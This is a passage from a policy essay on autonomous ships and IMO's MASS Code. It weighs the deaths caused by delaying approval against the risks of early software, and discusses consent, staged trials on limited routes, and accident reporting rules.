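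Two self-driving car companies have already gone through something like this. Teoh and colleagues recall that an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and that a car run by the company Cruise later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Both programmes shut down, but Waymo continued and grew, so the damage was largely limited to those two companies.

Shipping has a less encouraging precedent in the Japanese nuclear-powered cargo ship *Mutsu*, which leaked a small amount of radiation on its first test at sea in 1974. Nobody was hurt, but fishermen kept the ship out of its home port for about 50 days. It completed its trials in the early 1990s after years of repairs, but never carried commercial cargo.

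The risk of a backlash is a good reason to be careful with the first autonomous ships, though officials could use it to justify almost any delay. They can reduce that risk by saying beforehand that the ships will have accidents, roughly how many they expect, and how many would make them stop. If a government promises that the ships will be safe, rather than safer than crewed ones, it will find them much harder to defend after the first death.

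### The people who never agreed

Software that cuts yearly deaths from 100 to 90 might do so by preventing 30 deaths and causing 20 others. The families of those 20 can truthfully say that an officer would have seen the boat and that nobody asked for their consent.

The regulator has a good answer if the software lowered everyone's risk, including that of those 20 people, because none of them would have had reason to refuse it beforehand. That answer fails if the software makes seafarers safer and fishermen less safe, which is the transfer of risk discussed earlier.

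It also fails when the early software is worse than a crew and the benefit comes later. Menon and Alexander use the term *long-term risk benefit* for the reasoning that more risk is acceptable now if one can demonstrate that fewer people will die in the long run. They want the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe, to justify this reasoning explicitly. They would use the reasoning only to refine other ways of balancing risks.

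Even that may be too permissive for ships. In the example, software that is 20 per cent worse kills 200 extra people in the first decade for the sake of people who will be at sea in the second and third. Doctors may not enrol patients in a dangerous trial without their consent, however many later patients would benefit. Patients can also leave the hospital, whereas a fisherman can avoid the trial only by giving up his fishing ground. A regulator shouldn't force that choice on him on the basis of a developer's forecast.

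Lack of consent is also an argument against delay. The seafarers who die while regulators wait for better evidence didn't agree to the wait, and many have as little influence over a flag state as the fishermen do.

### Keeping the officer and adding the software

So far the example has compared the software with crewed ships as they are. An owner could instead install the software as an adviser that warns the officer on watch and sounds an alarm if nobody reacts. Suppose this saves eight of the ten lives a year that the early software would save if it were in command. Refusing to let the software take command would then lead to two extra deaths a year instead of ten.

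The adviser changes the uncertain regulator's calculation even more. It saves 80 lives over ten years, so handing over command is the better choice only if 100p − 200(1 − p) is greater than 80. The regulator would have to be more than 93 per cent sure that the software is better than a crew, compared with two thirds before. If officers came to rely on the adviser too much and it saved only five lives a year, the threshold would still be 83 per cent.

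A ship with nobody aboard would spare seafarers from falls, fumes and shifting cargo, but software that only advises the crew or runs the bridge would not. The argument that delay leads to deaths is therefore weak for an unmanned bridge with the crew asleep below, and much stronger for a ship with nobody aboard.

The number of deaths a delay leads to depends on how many ships it holds back. At the illustrative rate used earlier of 0.002 crew deaths per ship per year, holding back 100 crewless ships for five years would lead to one seafarer's death. Holding back a fleet as large as today's 13,669 large bulk carriers for the same period would lead to about 137. Any harm the crewless ships would have done to others should be subtracted from both figures. Some of those deaths could be prevented in other ways, such as testing the moisture of ore before loading, which governments can require without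 waiting for any software.

### Who thinks the rules are too strict, and who too weak

IMO wants the MASS Code to avoid unintended regulatory barriers to new technology and to allow solutions that are "demonstrably safe". The Code doesn't rank these objectives, and they conflict whenever there isn't enough evidence to show that a promising ship is safe.

Few people in shipping seem to argue publicly that existing rules already cause deaths, perhaps because the Code is voluntary and so new. Albrecht and colleagues come closest to calling a requirement excessive when they question whether to insist on meaningful human control. Ogg, who measures crewless ships against a faultless bridge team, wants a stricter standard than the Code's.

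Strict standards of this kind can lead to more deaths. Software that cuts deaths by 60 per cent is two and a half times as safe as a crew. A regulator that demanded the fourfold improvement the Chinese survey respondents wanted from cars would reject the software in the example for all 30 years, and none of the 1,300 lives would be saved. Demanding thousands of accident-free ship-years before certification would have much the same effect.

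More critics think the safeguards are too weak than too strict. They include the IMO delegations worried about overstretched flag states, most respondents to the Nautilus Federation's survey, Ramidi on staffing ashore, and the American accident investigators on small uncrewed craft.

Morgan takes a more favourable view of the Code, calling the master's ability to intervene "a hard condition, not a general aspiration". But the Code is voluntary, so each flag state decides how binding that condition is.

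Industry is better organised than most of these critics. PortNews' *South Korea launches council to shape mandatory IMO autonomous ship rules* describes a body of 20 organisations that will look for Korean research results to bring into international standards. It lists the ministry, a classification society, shipping and shipbuilding companies, universities and research bodies as members, but no seafarers' union or fishing association. Governments need the companies' operating experience to write good rules, but companies with ships to sell will notice an unnecessary rule sooner than a missing safeguard.

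### Starting on limited routes

A regulator can admit some ships rather than all or none. Suppose the regulator in the example lets the early software steer 5 per cent of the traffic for ten years. If the software is 20 per cent worse than a crew, ten more people die, compared with 200 if it steered all the traffic. If it is 10 per cent better, it saves five lives instead of 100. But if engineers gain enough experience from those ships to finish the better version on time, the trial saves 600 lives that a complete ban would have lost. The fishermen on the trial routes would still need the separate limit and the say over routes proposed earlier.

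Counting deaths in a trial this small won't settle how safe the software is. If crewed ships carried 5 per cent of the traffic, about 50 people would die in ten years. With the software, about 45 would die if it is 10 per cent safer and 60 if it is 20 per cent worse, but chance alone moves such a count by about seven either way. The regulator will have to rely mostly on near misses, takeovers and the other evidence described in the previous section.

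The MASS Code already allows this approach through provisional certificates. Local approval can also help, because an officer responsible for one port is more likely than officials in a distant flag state to know where the small boats fish. In June 2026 the US Coast Guard issued guidance to its district commanders, port captains and inspection officers on judging uncrewed and remotely controlled operations by their risk, according to The National Law Review's *The IMO Adopts the First Global Code for Autonomous Ships*.

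IMO's experience-building phase is meant to turn such trials into rules. Morgan describes the voluntary period as a structured process of learning, "not a delay". So far this is an intention, since the framework for the phase was not ready when the Code took effect.

American car regulators have made mistakes that IMO can avoid. Since 2021 they have required companies to report crashes but not mileage, which is why Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Several companies sometimes reported the same crash, so the 1,692 records covered only 977 incidents. The records don't distinguish a person who steers remotely from one who only gives advice. IMO's template should therefore require hours sailed as well as accidents, one record per accident, and a statement of who or what was in control just before it.

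Each stage also has to be reversible. Until a ship has finished its trials, the owner should keep the cabins, lifeboats and enough qualified officers to sail it conventionally. The flag state should decide in advance which events would send the ship back to the previous stage. The first routes should be those where a mistake would endanger the fewest people outside the ship. That favours the open ocean over the crowded coasts where small cargo ships lose the most seafarers. Good results on the ocean won't prove that the software is ready for the coast, so the ships whose crews have the most to gain may be the last to use it.

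Delay causes more avoidable deaths as the software improves. In the example, each year without the early version leads to ten such deaths, and each year without the better version leads to 60. A flag state can justify being strict with the first ships, but if it keeps the same trial periods and traffic caps once the evidence is good, each year of delay will cause six times as many deaths. It could put a review date in every provisional certificate and commit to publishing its reasons if it extends the restrictions.
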